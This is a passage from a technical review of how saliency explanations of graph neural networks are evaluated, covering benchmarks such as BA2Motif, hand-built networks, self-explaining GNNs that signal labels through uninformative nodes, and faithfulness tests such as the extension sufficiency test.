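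Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that their other scores have the same ambiguity, because they can't guarantee that their networks use the intended patterns. B-XAIC has no editing test that could resolve it.

### Networks with weights set by hand

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 GNNs by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects one chemical pattern. Each network made no errors in tests on more than five million molecules without its pattern and on molecules with it. If an explainer highlights the wrong atoms for one of these networks, the error comes from the explainer.

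Integrated gradients did best, provided that the network's final step let gradients through. For most patterns, it ranked all the pattern atoms first in every test molecule, but for one pattern it failed in about 15% of molecules. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than random rankings. So when a map disagrees with an exact rule, the model may not be at fault, and an edit like those of McCloskey and colleagues is needed before concluding that it is.

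Matuszek and colleagues found the cause of one failure. In a molecule with the pattern, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern a higher score than an amine group inside it, even though fading out only that carbon never changes the prediction. The carbon scored higher because integrated gradients starts from a blank molecule and fades in all the atoms together. Partway along, the network is close to its threshold, and a little extra signal from the carbon raises the output. The method adds this temporary effect to the carbon's score, although the effect has vanished by the time the molecule is complete.

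On molecules without the pattern, the explainers in this test almost never singled out an atom, whereas in B-XAIC they often did. So some of the false highlights in B-XAIC may correctly show that trained networks respond to atoms outside the rule. But a hand-built network that outputs exactly zero is also easier to explain, and Matuszek and colleagues caution that their results don't show how common any failure is in trained GNNs.

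They also built a second network for one of the patterns, which makes the same predictions as the first on real molecules but includes redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients gave a perfect ranking for the first network but spread the scores across the molecule for the second. A map's agreement with a rule can therefore depend on how the network computes the rule, as well as on whether it uses the right rule.

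## Synthetic graphs that two different rules classify correctly

Even when a chemical rule determines every label, a network trained on real molecules can instead learn other patterns that tend to accompany the rule. Synthetic graphs can have the same problem. A researcher generates random graphs, attaches a small pattern called a motif to some of them, labels each graph by its motif, and uses the motif as the reference explanation. But a network may reach the same labels by a different rule, and a correct saliency map of that network won't necessarily match the motif.

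### Three networks with perfect accuracy

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that two different rules can correctly classify the graphs in datasets that researchers commonly use to test explainers. They studied four such datasets, each built from Barabási–Albert graphs. These graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, so a few nodes become hubs.

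| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | Ring of five nodes | House (a square with a triangle on top) |
| BA2grid | No motif | 3 × 3 grid |
| GridHouse | A grid or a house | A grid and a house |
| HouseColors | At least one blue house | At least one green house |

In HouseColors, each node's feature is its colour. In the other three datasets, every node has the same feature, so a network can use only the edges.

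Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures on each dataset: a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a graph convolution model (GC) and a graph echo state network (GESN). GC uses separate weights for a node and for its neighbours. GESN is a recursive model whose message-passing weights stay at their initial random values, so training adjusts only the final classifier. The best network of each type classified every graph correctly, including the held-out test graphs.

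They then computed the AUROC of each saliency map against the planted motif. On HouseColors, integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) scored at least 0.94 for all three networks. On the other datasets, they scored between 0.82 and 1.0 for GIN and GC, but between 0.70 and 0.81 for GESN. Someone running an ordinary benchmark study would have concluded that these explainers work less well on echo state networks.

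GNNExplainer mostly scored close to random, and Fontanesi and colleagues dropped it as unreliable. They did not test it against the alternative rule they later found, so a wrong reference may explain some of its low scores. A wrong reference can't explain its score of 0.52 for GIN on HouseColors, because the other two explainers scored 0.99 on the same network.

### Average degree as an alternative rule

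A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Each edge adds 1 to the degree of two nodes, so a graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ edges has average degree

$$\bar d = \frac{2E}{N}.$$

In BA2Motif, the random part of each graph is a tree, a connected graph with no loops, with 20 nodes and 19 edges. Attaching a ring of five nodes adds the ring's five edges and one connecting edge, which makes 25 edges among 25 nodes and an average degree of 2. A five-node house has six edges, so attaching one instead makes 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly without having to recognise a house, by checking whether the average degree is above, say, 2.04.

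This rule is also easy for a GNN to compute, because one layer of message passing is enough. If every node has the feature 1, adding up a node's neighbours' features gives its degree, and averaging over the nodes gives the average degree.

Fontanesi and colleagues report the range of average degrees in each class.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Does a threshold separate the classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
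| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 | Yes |
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 | Yes |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 | Yes |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 | No |

The motifs themselves cause the separation. Suppose that one would have to delete $c$ edges from a connected graph to get rid of all its loops. The graph then has $N - 1 + c$ edges, and its average degree is

$$\bar d = 2 + \frac{2(c-1)}{N}.$$

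A tree has $c = 0$, a ring 1, a house 2 and a 3 × 3 grid 4. The average degree is therefore below 2 for a tree, exactly 2 for a tree with a ring, and above 2 for a tree with a house or a grid, whatever the size of the graph. Both rules would still classify every graph correctly if more graphs of the same kind were added to BA2Motif or BA2grid.

In GridHouse, by contrast, both classes have an average degree above 2. A graph of $N$ nodes has an average degree of $2 + 6/N$ if it contains only a grid, and $2 + 10/N$ if it contains a grid and a house. A 20-node graph with only a grid therefore has an average degree of 2.30, while a 40-node graph with both motifs would have 2.25, so a threshold on average degree would misclassify at least one of them. A researcher could remove the shortcut from GridHouse by varying the size of the graphs more.

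Some brain studies happen to rule out this shortcut. Kim and Ye kept the strongest 30% of correlations for each person, so everyone's graph had the same number of edges and the same average degree. Other properties, such as how unevenly the edges are spread over the regions, could still differ between the groups.

### Scores under the two rules

If a network relies on the average degree, nodes with many edges push its output towards class 1. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore built an alternative reference explanation from all nodes with a degree above 3 and rescored the same maps against it. These are the results for BA2Motif.

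| Network | Explainer | AUROC, planted motif | AUROC, high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

For GESN, the CAM score rises from 0.769 against the house motif to 1.0 against the degree rule. CAM ranked the nodes almost exactly as a map of the degree rule should, so its lower score against the motif did not mean that the explainer had failed. For GIN, the integrated gradients score falls from 1.0 to 0.412, so the map that matched the house perfectly ranks hubs slightly below other nodes.

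The GC network is the most troubling case. With integrated gradients, it scores 0.893 against the planted motif, which most papers would report as a success, but 0.958 against the high-degree nodes. Both scores are high even though the two references barely overlap. A house node has two or three neighbours inside the house, so its degree can exceed 3 only if the edge from the tree joins one of the two corners under the roof.

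Suppose a graph of 25 nodes has two hubs, both outside the house, and a map ranks the hubs first, the five house nodes next and everything else last. The map's AUROC against the hubs is 1.0. There are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of a house node and an outside node, and the map ranks the house node higher in all but the ten pairs that include a hub, so its AUROC against the house is 0.90. A map can thus score at least 0.9 against two references that share no nodes, so a high score against the house does not show that the network uses the house.

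The explainers also disagree about the same network. For GIN on BA2Motif, integrated gradients point clearly to the motif, while CAM scores fairly high against both references. On BA2grid, switching to the degree rule raises GIN's score with integrated gradients from 0.863 to 1.0 but lowers its CAM score from 0.954 to 0.822.

Integrated gradients probably deserve less weight here. On the three datasets with a degree rule, their score rises under that rule for eight of the nine networks. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the constant features, because changing the feature of a node with many neighbours affects the output most, whatever the network has learned. CAM's results are more consistent. Under the degree rule, its score rises to 1.0 for GESN on all three datasets and falls for GIN on all three.

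Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN tends to use the degree rule and that GIN and GC tend to use the planted motif. The evidence is good for GESN and reasonable for GIN, but weaker for GC, because both explainers match the degree rule better than the motif on BA2Motif. Using explainers to find out which rule a network follows, and then using that rule to judge the explainers, is also somewhat circular. The table of average degrees avoids this problem because it shows that two rules fit the data without using any explainer.

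### Why removing the house would not settle it

Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the graph could easily give the wrong impression on BA2Motif. A network that only checks whether the average degree exceeds 2.04 cannot recognise houses, yet the house would pass this test as an explanation of its predictions. The house alone has five nodes, six edges and an average degree of 2.4, so the network still predicts "house", which makes the house sufficient. Without the house, the remaining tree has an average degree of 1.9 and the prediction changes, which makes the house necessary as well.

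The explanation is right in a limited sense, since the extra edge that raises the average degree enough to change the classification is inside the house. But a reader who sees the house highlighted will wrongly conclude that the network detects houses. The result also depends on how the network combines its nodes. If it added up the degrees instead of averaging them, the rule would require a total of about 52. The house alone has a total of only 12, so it would fail the sufficiency test even though the rule is essentially the same.

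A better test uses a graph on which the two rules disagree. One can be made from a tree and a ring by adding an edge between two nodes of the tree without creating a house. The resulting graph has 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08. A network that follows the degree rule will change its prediction to "house", but one that detects houses should not. This is the same idea as McCloskey and colleagues' edited molecules. Fontanesi and colleagues report no test of this kind, and it would be an easy way to check their conclusion about GC.

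### Partial motifs and missing motifs

The average degree is an extreme case because it has little to do with the shape of the motif. A network may also need only part of what the researcher planted. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) describes common pitfalls in synthetic data generation, evaluation metrics and the presentation of the explanation. In BA-Shapes, a widely used synthetic dataset, many house-shaped motifs are attached to one large graph, and the network must predict each node's position in a house. The usual reference explanation is the whole house, but a triangle or a square might be enough for some of these predictions.

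The scores depend on the choice of reference. A house has six edges, three of which form the triangle. If a network used only the triangle and an explainer reported exactly those three edges, its precision against the whole house would be 1 and its recall 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, the best of four explainers on BA-Shapes also had an F1 of 0.67. That explainer may simply have made mistakes, but a perfect explanation of a network that used only the triangle would get the same score.

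Longa and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in a dataset like BA2grid. The random part contains no squares, so a single square is enough to identify the grid, and a network doesn't need to learn the other nodes.

Longa and colleagues also found a problem that a smaller reference would not fix. A network with two classes can learn the pattern for one class and predict the other whenever that pattern is absent, which they call laziness. In their version of GridHouse, plausibility and faithfulness rose together for graphs that contained both motifs, but for graphs with only one motif, maps with high plausibility had low faithfulness scores. Those maps highlighted the grid or the house, while the more faithful maps included part of the random graph. Only one combination of network and explainer scored reasonably well on both measures.

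Laziness would explain this pattern. If a network predicts class 1 when it finds both a grid and a house, and class 0 otherwise, it puts a graph with only a house in class 0 because the grid is missing. A saliency map cannot highlight a missing grid. HouseColors probably has the same weakness, although average degree cannot separate its classes. A network could predict "green" when it detects a green house and "blue" otherwise, and Longa and colleagues found that no combination of network and explainer scored well on both colours. Saliency maps for the healthy controls in a brain study could be misleading for the same reason.

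Longa and colleagues' clearest example is a counting task called Stars. Each input is a random graph with star-shaped motifs attached, and the network must classify it as having one star, two stars, or three or four. The six architectures that learned the task reached about 99% accuracy. Longa and colleagues then removed the random graph and gave the networks only the planted explanation, which was one, two, three or four stars. Every network classified all of these as having three or four stars.

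One or two stars alone are therefore not sufficient for the correct prediction. Bare stars are unlike anything in the training data, so the networks may still count stars when the random graph is present. Even so, an explainer that highlighted exactly the planted stars would get a perfect plausibility score and a poor faithfulness score.

On the same task, two explainers of one GIN gave opposite results. For graphs with two stars, CAM gave the centre of each star the highest score, while integrated gradients gave higher scores to the outer nodes. The two explainers had nearly identical plausibility and faithfulness scores, so neither metric would help someone choose between their different explanations of how the network recognises a star.

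### Redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak models

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had already warned about such comparisons in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) describes three of the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified.

Evidence is redundant when more than one part of the input, or more than one rule, leads to the right label. The network may use only one of them, and the reference may mark another. BA2Motif is an example, but redundancy can also arise within a single rule. Faber and colleagues designed a benchmark in which an infection spreads along the directed edges of a random graph. Longa and colleagues used a version with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, where a node gets label 1 if an infected node can reach it in one or two steps. At the density they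 chose, a rough calculation suggests that about 45% of the nodes with label 1 have two or more infected nodes within reach. For these nodes, each path from an infected node is a complete explanation, and one can't tell from the label which path the network used.

An explanation is trivial if a method could find it without examining the network. If random nodes match the reference fairly well, a good score means little. On Agarwal and colleagues' main synthetic dataset, with a GIN as the network, random nodes scored 0.15 for overlap with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. SubgraphX, the best of eight explainers, scored 0.32, and GNNExplainer scored 0.10, below random.

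The last pitfall is a weak model. A network that often predicts the wrong label has probably not learned the planted rule, so there is no reason to expect its explanations to match the rule. High accuracy is a sensible requirement for a benchmark, but the GESN result shows that even perfect accuracy is not enough. In a tutorial on interpreting GNNs, Khan and Mobaraki (2023) add two more pitfalls, bias and a poor fit between the architecture and the task.

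Agarwal and colleagues deal with redundancy by listing every valid reference for a graph and scoring each map against the one it matches best. This is fair to an explainer that finds a different valid path from the one the researcher had in mind. It also makes the test easier to pass, and a map can score well by matching a valid rule that the network does not use. Most importantly, the method only covers rules that somebody has thought of, so scoring maps against several possible houses would not have revealed the average-degree rule.

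### When planted motifs rank explainers correctly

Planted motifs can still help a researcher choose between explainers. This requires only ranking the explainers correctly, and a flawed reference may still do that. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* provides the best evidence that this can happen. It compared four explainers on three datasets: BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles (a similar dataset with rings), and the filtered mutagenicity data.

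The paper scored each explainer against the planted or chemical motif, and separately by how often its highlighted parts passed tests of necessity and sufficiency. The harmonic mean of the two pass rates gives a single faithfulness score.

The paper then measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of explainers that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

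| Dataset | Faithfulness and F1 against the motif | Faithfulness and accuracy against the motif |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | $\tau$ = 1.00, $\rho$ = 1.00 | $\tau$ = 0.66, $\rho$ = 0.79 |
| Tree-Cycles | $\tau$ = 1.00, $\rho$ = 1.00 | $\tau$ = 1.00, $\rho$ = 1.00 |
| Filtered mutagenicity data | $\tau$ = 1.00, $\rho$ = 1.00 | $\tau$ = 0.66, $\rho$ = 0.79 |

These results are strong, but four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly on one dataset about 4% of the time. Agreement on all three datasets is much less likely to be luck, but the datasets are not independent tests because each compares the same four methods. The paper's own method, which directly optimises necessity and sufficiency, came first on both measures on all three datasets.

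The conditions were also favourable, because the networks were about 98% accurate and the filtering of the mutagenicity data had removed every molecule that broke the rule. Any shortcut may have been inside the motif. If a network uses only the triangle in BA-Shapes, an explainer that concentrates on the house will still capture the triangle, so it will tend to do well on both measures. The order should be less reliable if the shortcut is elsewhere in the graph or the network is inaccurate. The paper's networks were only about 70% accurate on two other datasets, but these have no reference explanation, so the correlation could not be checked there.

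A larger comparison is less encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues published overlap and faithfulness scores for eight explainers on their main synthetic dataset. The Spearman correlation between the two scores is about 0.25 for a GIN and 0.52 for a graph convolutional network. SubgraphX ranks first on both scores for both networks, but GNNExplainer ranks last on overlap and fourth on faithfulness for the GIN. The faithfulness score covers only sufficiency, which may explain part of the difference.

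So a planted motif can probably identify an explainer that is much better than the others when the network is accurate and the motif contains everything that separates the classes. It is less reliable for ranking the rest. Even a correct ranking of explainers does not validate any single map, as a paper about one brain classifier or one set of genes would need to do.

### Benchmarks mined from real molecules

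Fontanesi, Micheli, Podda and Tortorella (2025) respond to these problems in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*. They obtain the reference from patterns that already separate the classes in real molecular datasets, instead of planting artificial motifs in random graphs.

They find the patterns with Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a procedure that closely resembles message passing. Every atom starts with a colour for its element. In each round, it gets a new colour determined by the colours of its neighbours. After three rounds, for example, two atoms have the same colour only if their surroundings look alike to a GNN with three layers. The method then proceeds as follows:

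1. Count how many molecules in each class contain each colour, and choose a colour that is much more common in one class.
2. Discard the molecules that break the rule, so that the colour appears in every remaining molecule of one class and in none of the other.
3. Mark the atoms around each occurrence of the colour as the reference explanation.

A variant uses two colours, one for each class. An ordinary GNN can distinguish these colours, so it can in principle learn the rule. The four researchers built 15 benchmarks this way from 11 datasets and provide a way to generate more than 2,000 others. The patterns need not be chemically meaningful.

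Their main recommendation is to use many benchmarks. When they compared four explainers and a random baseline, they needed at least seven datasets before the ranking was statistically significant at the 1% level. A comparison on two or three familiar datasets could easily produce a different winner. Across all 15 datasets, CAM was significantly better than the rest, and the other three explainers were not clearly better than random. On one dataset, plain gradients ranked nearly all the marked atoms last, with an AUROC of 0.02, while CAM scored 1.00 for the same network.

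This approach makes the graphs more realistic and the comparisons less dependent on luck, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks use the chosen pattern. Some of them reached an F1 of only 0.92 or 0.93 on test molecules, so they had not learned the rule exactly. The filtering ensures that the pattern separates the remaining molecules, although another pattern, or part of the same one, may separate them equally well. The 2025 paper cites the earlier discovery of alternative rules as a weakness of synthetic datasets, but its own procedure doesn't search for them. Such a search would be fairly easy to add. The colour counts could reveal other colours that separate the filtered molecules, and a simple classifier given only the number of atoms, number of bonds and average degree could detect shortcuts like the one in BA2Motif.

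## Self-explaining graph networks whose highlighted nodes do not carry the decision

Explainers such as integrated gradients examine a network after training and can misdescribe it. A self-explaining GNN is meant to avoid this problem by first selecting part of the graph and then classifying from that part alone, so that the selected part contains the reasons for the decision. However, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that such a network can classify every graph correctly while highlighting nodes that give no information about how it reached the label.

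### A selector and a classifier

A self-explaining GNN has two parts that train together. The selector $e$ receives the whole graph $G$ and gives every node a score between 0 and 1. The nodes with high scores form the explanation $R$. The classifier $g$ receives only $R$ and outputs the label:

$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R).$$

Training rewards correct predictions, and most designs also push the network towards short explanations. SMGNN adds a penalty that grows with the share of nodes selected. GSAT treats each score as the probability of keeping a node and pulls these probabilities towards a preset value. DIR keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes.

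This design guarantees that the classifier uses nothing outside $R$, but it doesn't limit what the selector uses. The selector is also a GNN and may be powerful enough to solve the whole task. If it computes the label itself, any highlight from which the classifier can decode that label will do.

### Signalling the label

Suppose every graph in a dataset contains the same few nodes, one for each class, which Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set. Because these nodes are always there, their presence gives no information about the label. In the theorem, a selector infers the label from the rest of the graph and highlights the anchor node assigned to that label, and a classifier maps the highlighted node back to the label. For five published designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, this pair achieves the lowest possible expected training loss.

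This is because the pair makes no mistakes and a single node is the shortest non-empty explanation, so no other pair can do better on the training objective. A second theorem extends the result to signals made of several nodes, which need not occur in every graph. If the signal is no larger than the correct explanation, signalling does at least as well on the training objective as highlighting the correct explanation. Strong pressure for short explanations can therefore favour signalling.

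The theorems show that such networks exist and that the objective does not rule them out. They don't show that training will find them.

### Counting red and blue nodes

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. The selector highlights the violet node in the first case and the green node in the second. The classifier outputs 1 for violet, 0 for green, and 0.5 for anything else.

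| Graph | Red | Blue | Green | Violet | Highlighted node | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | 30 | 20 | 1 | 1 | Green | 0 |
| After recolouring four red nodes blue | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 | Green | 0 |
| After recolouring two more | 24 | 26 | 1 | 1 | Violet | 1 |

All three predictions are correct. Recolouring the last two nodes switched the explanation from green to violet, although the green and violet nodes did not change.

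The network reached its decision by comparing 30 red nodes with 20 blue ones, but its explanation shows a green node and none of the red or blue ones. Every graph contains a green node, whatever its label, and someone who saw only the green and violet nodes of each graph could do no better than guess the label. A reader would still conclude that green nodes are related to label 0, because the explanation is short, the network highlights the green node for every graph with label 0 and for no other, and the classifier does depend on that node.

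The choice of colours is also arbitrary. A network that highlighted violet for label 0 and green for label 1 would be just as accurate, so two perfect networks could give opposite explanations of the same graph.

Ordinary message passing could not produce this behaviour, because a node without edges receives no messages. The networks in these experiments also add up the values of all nodes at every layer, so the green node's score can depend on every red and blue node in the graph.

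Brain graphs can meet the theorem's main condition. In Kim and Ye's data, every person's graph had the same 400 labelled regions as nodes. A self-explaining GNN trained on such graphs could signal "female" through one region and "male" through another, though Kim and Ye did not use one. In the earlier example, where papers implicated 60 of 116 regions, an arbitrarily chosen signal region would match earlier findings about half the time. Azzolin and colleagues did not test brain graphs, so this risk is hypothetical. Retraining from several random starts would be a simple check, since an arbitrary signal would probably change between runs.

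### What ordinary training produced

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) had already found that the faithfulness of self-explaining graph networks depended heavily on the dataset, and concluded that it was hard to call them faithful by design.

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual objectives, choosing settings that favour short explanations. They then applied their extension sufficiency test, which deletes random nodes and edges outside the explanation and rejects the explanation if the network's prediction changes. The table gives averages over several random starts, and its last column describes the examples they show.

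| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the examples highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digit images | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Digit images | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms, such as carbon or nitrogen |
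| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Single atoms, such as carbon or hydrogen |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

SMGNN came close to the theorem's construction on the red and blue nodes. In one run, it highlighted the green and violet nodes for label 0 and nothing for label 1. An empty explanation signals the label as well as a violet node does. The rejection rate had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs.

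GSAT's explanations of the same data are harder to judge because they are plausible but leave out most of what the network used. They highlight a red node for label 0 and a blue node for label 1, which fits the task, and a reader who knew the rule might well approve. But nearly every graph contains both colours, and one red node doesn't show that the network compared two totals.

On MUTAG, GSAT highlighted individual atoms rather than functional groups like the nitro group. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can judge these explanations by eye, because the full rule for mutagenicity is unknown. The 64.5% also depends on a cutoff. In the examples shown, most atoms scored about 0.85, below the 0.9 needed to count as highlighted. A cutoff of 0.8 would have selected nearly the whole molecule, leaving almost nothing to delete in the test.

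Plausibility and faithfulness did coincide on the digit images. Each image is a graph of small patches, and the reference explanation is the patches that belong to the digit. GSAT's scores matched the reference with an AUROC of 0.825, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN's AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and the test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. A reader who chose between the two networks by plausibility would have chosen correctly. However, GSAT's explanations were also fairly large, which makes the test easier to pass.

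However, Azzolin and colleagues also obtained explanations that matched human expectations but omitted attributes the models relied on.

### Why a faithfulness score is not enough

The obvious response is to stop relying on plausibility and measure faithfulness instead. But the usual scores can also approve the green node.

For a graph with label 0, Fid− gives the network only the green node. With no red or blue nodes, the result is a tie, and the selector highlights green for ties. The prediction stays at 0, so the explanation passes. The violet node fails the same test because it also produces a tie, which changes the prediction from 1 to 0. The two explanations are equally uninformative, and their Fid− results differ only because of the rule for ties.

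Fid+ removes the green node instead. The classifier then loses its signal and outputs 0.5, so the green node counts as necessary. The violet node passes for the same reason. All necessity tests have this problem, because the classifier depends on the signal regardless of what the selector based it on.

Some newer scores delete only edges. They approve both nodes, since deleting edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.

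Azzolin and colleagues applied several tests to explanations they knew to be unfaithful. On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only 4 to 5% of them, while the extension sufficiency test rejected 94 to 97%. The Fid+ scores would have looked excellent, because removing the highlighted atoms changed the model's output by 69 to 79 percentage points on average. These explanations consisted of carbon or hydrogen atoms, which are common in both classes. Removing all the carbon from a molecule leaves very little of it, so the output would probably change whatever the network had learned.

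No existing score failed on every dataset. Fid− did badly on the sentences, and several other sufficiency scores rejected almost no explanations on the red and blue nodes. A researcher who picked one score in advance could not have known whether it suited the data.

### The extension sufficiency test

The extension sufficiency test (EST) looks for the worst case among all graphs that contain the explanation $R$ and lie inside the original graph $G$:

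$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The selector has to run again on each altered graph $G'$. If only the classifier ran, it would receive the same $R$ every time and the explanation would always pass.

Taking the maximum matters because an average can hide a rare but revealing change. In the example with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, deleting 11 red nodes leaves 19 red and 20 blue. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the prediction changes even though the green node is still there, and the test correctly rejects the explanation.

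Checking every possible $G'$ is impossible in practice. With 51 nodes outside the explanation, there are about two million billion ($2^{51}$) ways to choose which nodes to keep, even before deleting any edges. Azzolin and colleagues therefore try 50 random versions, keeping each outside node with probability one half and then each remaining edge with the same probability. They count a prediction as changed if the class changes or if the output of a two-class network falls between 0.4 and 0.6. The test runs the network 50 times per explanation, while Fid− needs only one extra run.

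Random sampling has a weakness that the red and blue nodes make easy to calculate. If a graph has $r$ red and $b$ blue nodes, with red ahead, the prediction changes when more blue nodes than red survive. The probability of this in one sample is

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(r+b,\ \tfrac12) > r\big).$$

| Red | Blue | Chance per sample | Chance of rejection, 50 samples | Chance of rejection, 1,000 samples |
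|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5.9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.31% | 14% | 96% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.00014% | 0.007% | 0.14% |

The green node is equally uninformative in all three graphs, but the test would almost never reject it in the last one. This may partly explain why the test detected only about half of the known unfaithful explanations in some of the red and blue experiments. For GSAT, raising the number of samples to 1,000 increased the rejection rate to about 65%. A low rejection rate is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks when one class leads by a wide margin. A search that deliberately deleted red nodes would find the change in prediction immediately.

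The test can also reject faithful explanations. Deleting half of a graph may leave something so unlike the training data that the prediction changes for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some good explanations than approve misleading ones. When they applied the test to explanations that contained all the information needed for the prediction, it rejected about 1% of them on the red and blue nodes and 1 to 7% on the digits. Two rival scores rejected far more, one of them between 35% and 93%. False rejections could be more common for molecules than for these simple datasets, because deleting a few atoms can produce something chemically impossible.

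Passing the test doesn't make an explanation informative, either. The whole graph always passes because nothing remains to delete, which is how GSAT got a rejection rate of zero on the sentences. In the task with red and blue nodes, when red nodes outnumber blue ones, an explanation that highlights all the red nodes passes because deleting blue nodes only increases red's lead. But the network also had to count the blue nodes. Adding blue nodes would reveal this, but the test only deletes nodes.

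### Graphs unlike the training data

All tests that remove parts of a graph give the model unfamiliar inputs. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed in *GInX-Eval* how badly this can distort faithfulness scores. They compared real explainers with three artificial ones. "Truth" gave the reference edges the highest scores, "Inverse" gave them the lowest, and "Random" ignored them.

On a dataset of digit images, Inverse got by far the best faithfulness score. On BA2Motif, the dataset of rings and houses, Random did best. These rankings alone do not prove that the scores are wrong, because a network might have ignored the reference, as some of Fontanesi and colleagues' networks apparently did. On MUTAG, however, the network's internal values for fragments of toxic molecules resembled those for non-toxic molecules. The network had never seen such fragments, so its response to them is weak evidence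 of how it handles whole molecules.

Amara and colleagues' remedy is to let the network adapt. They remove the top-scoring 10% of edges from every graph, continue training the network on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score after removing a fraction $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t),$$

so a high score means that the removed edges carried information that the network could not recover.

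This worked well on synthetic graphs with houses and grids. With the extra training, accuracy held steady for Inverse, which removed the uninformative edges first, and fell sharply for Truth. Without it, accuracy fell even for Inverse. But researchers must repeat the extra training for every explainer and every fraction, and Amara and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for routine use. Like other retraining tests, the procedure doesn't show which edges the original network used.

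*NICE*, a more recent method, changes the removal step instead. *NICE* compared two ways of suppressing everything outside a reference explanation: ordinary masking and corruption with noise. Masking more often left the network with little confidence in its original prediction, while noise kept that confidence closer to normal. A good explanation may therefore get a low sufficiency score because of the masking.

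### What counts as removal

Faithfulness scores also depend on choices that papers often leave unstated. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) scored the sufficiency of explanations from three networks while varying how they altered the rest of the graph. One network, CIGA, ranked last with a score of 65 when the replacement parts came from familiar graphs, and first with 85 when they came from unfamiliar ones.

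They also showed that Fid+ does not penalise padding an explanation with irrelevant edges. Suppose that nodes form a line, $u_1, u_2, u_3$ and so on, and a one-layer GNN classifies $u_1$. Only $u_2$ can send it a message, so the edge between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is exactly the right explanation, and the entire line is a nearly useless one. Yet removing either explanation cuts $u_1$ off from $u_2$, so Fid+ is the same for both. They therefore delete a fixed number of edges from every explanation, so that padding lowers the chance of deleting an important edge. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34, while a randomised version of Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

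A perfect score isn't always desirable. If a GNN gives a different output for every different input, any change outside the explanation changes the output at least slightly. An explanation is then perfectly sufficient only if it includes every part of the input that can affect the output, which makes it uninformative.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that even "removing an edge" has two meanings. When a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each message has a weight of 1/3. If a researcher deletes two of the edges from the graph, the network recalculates the average and the remaining message gets a weight of 1. If the researcher keeps the edges but sets their messages to zero, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3.

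The difference disappears in a graph isomorphism network, which sums messages without weighting them. It persists in graph convolutional networks and graph attention networks, which several of the brain studies used. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients, one for each meaning of removal, and scored both edge rankings both ways. They had enough data for 11 combinations of a dataset with a convolutional or attention network. In 10 of them, the rankings' relative performance depended on the meaning used for scoring, and in nine each ranking did better under its own meaning. So one explainer may look more faithful than another simply because the evaluator removes edges the way it assumes.

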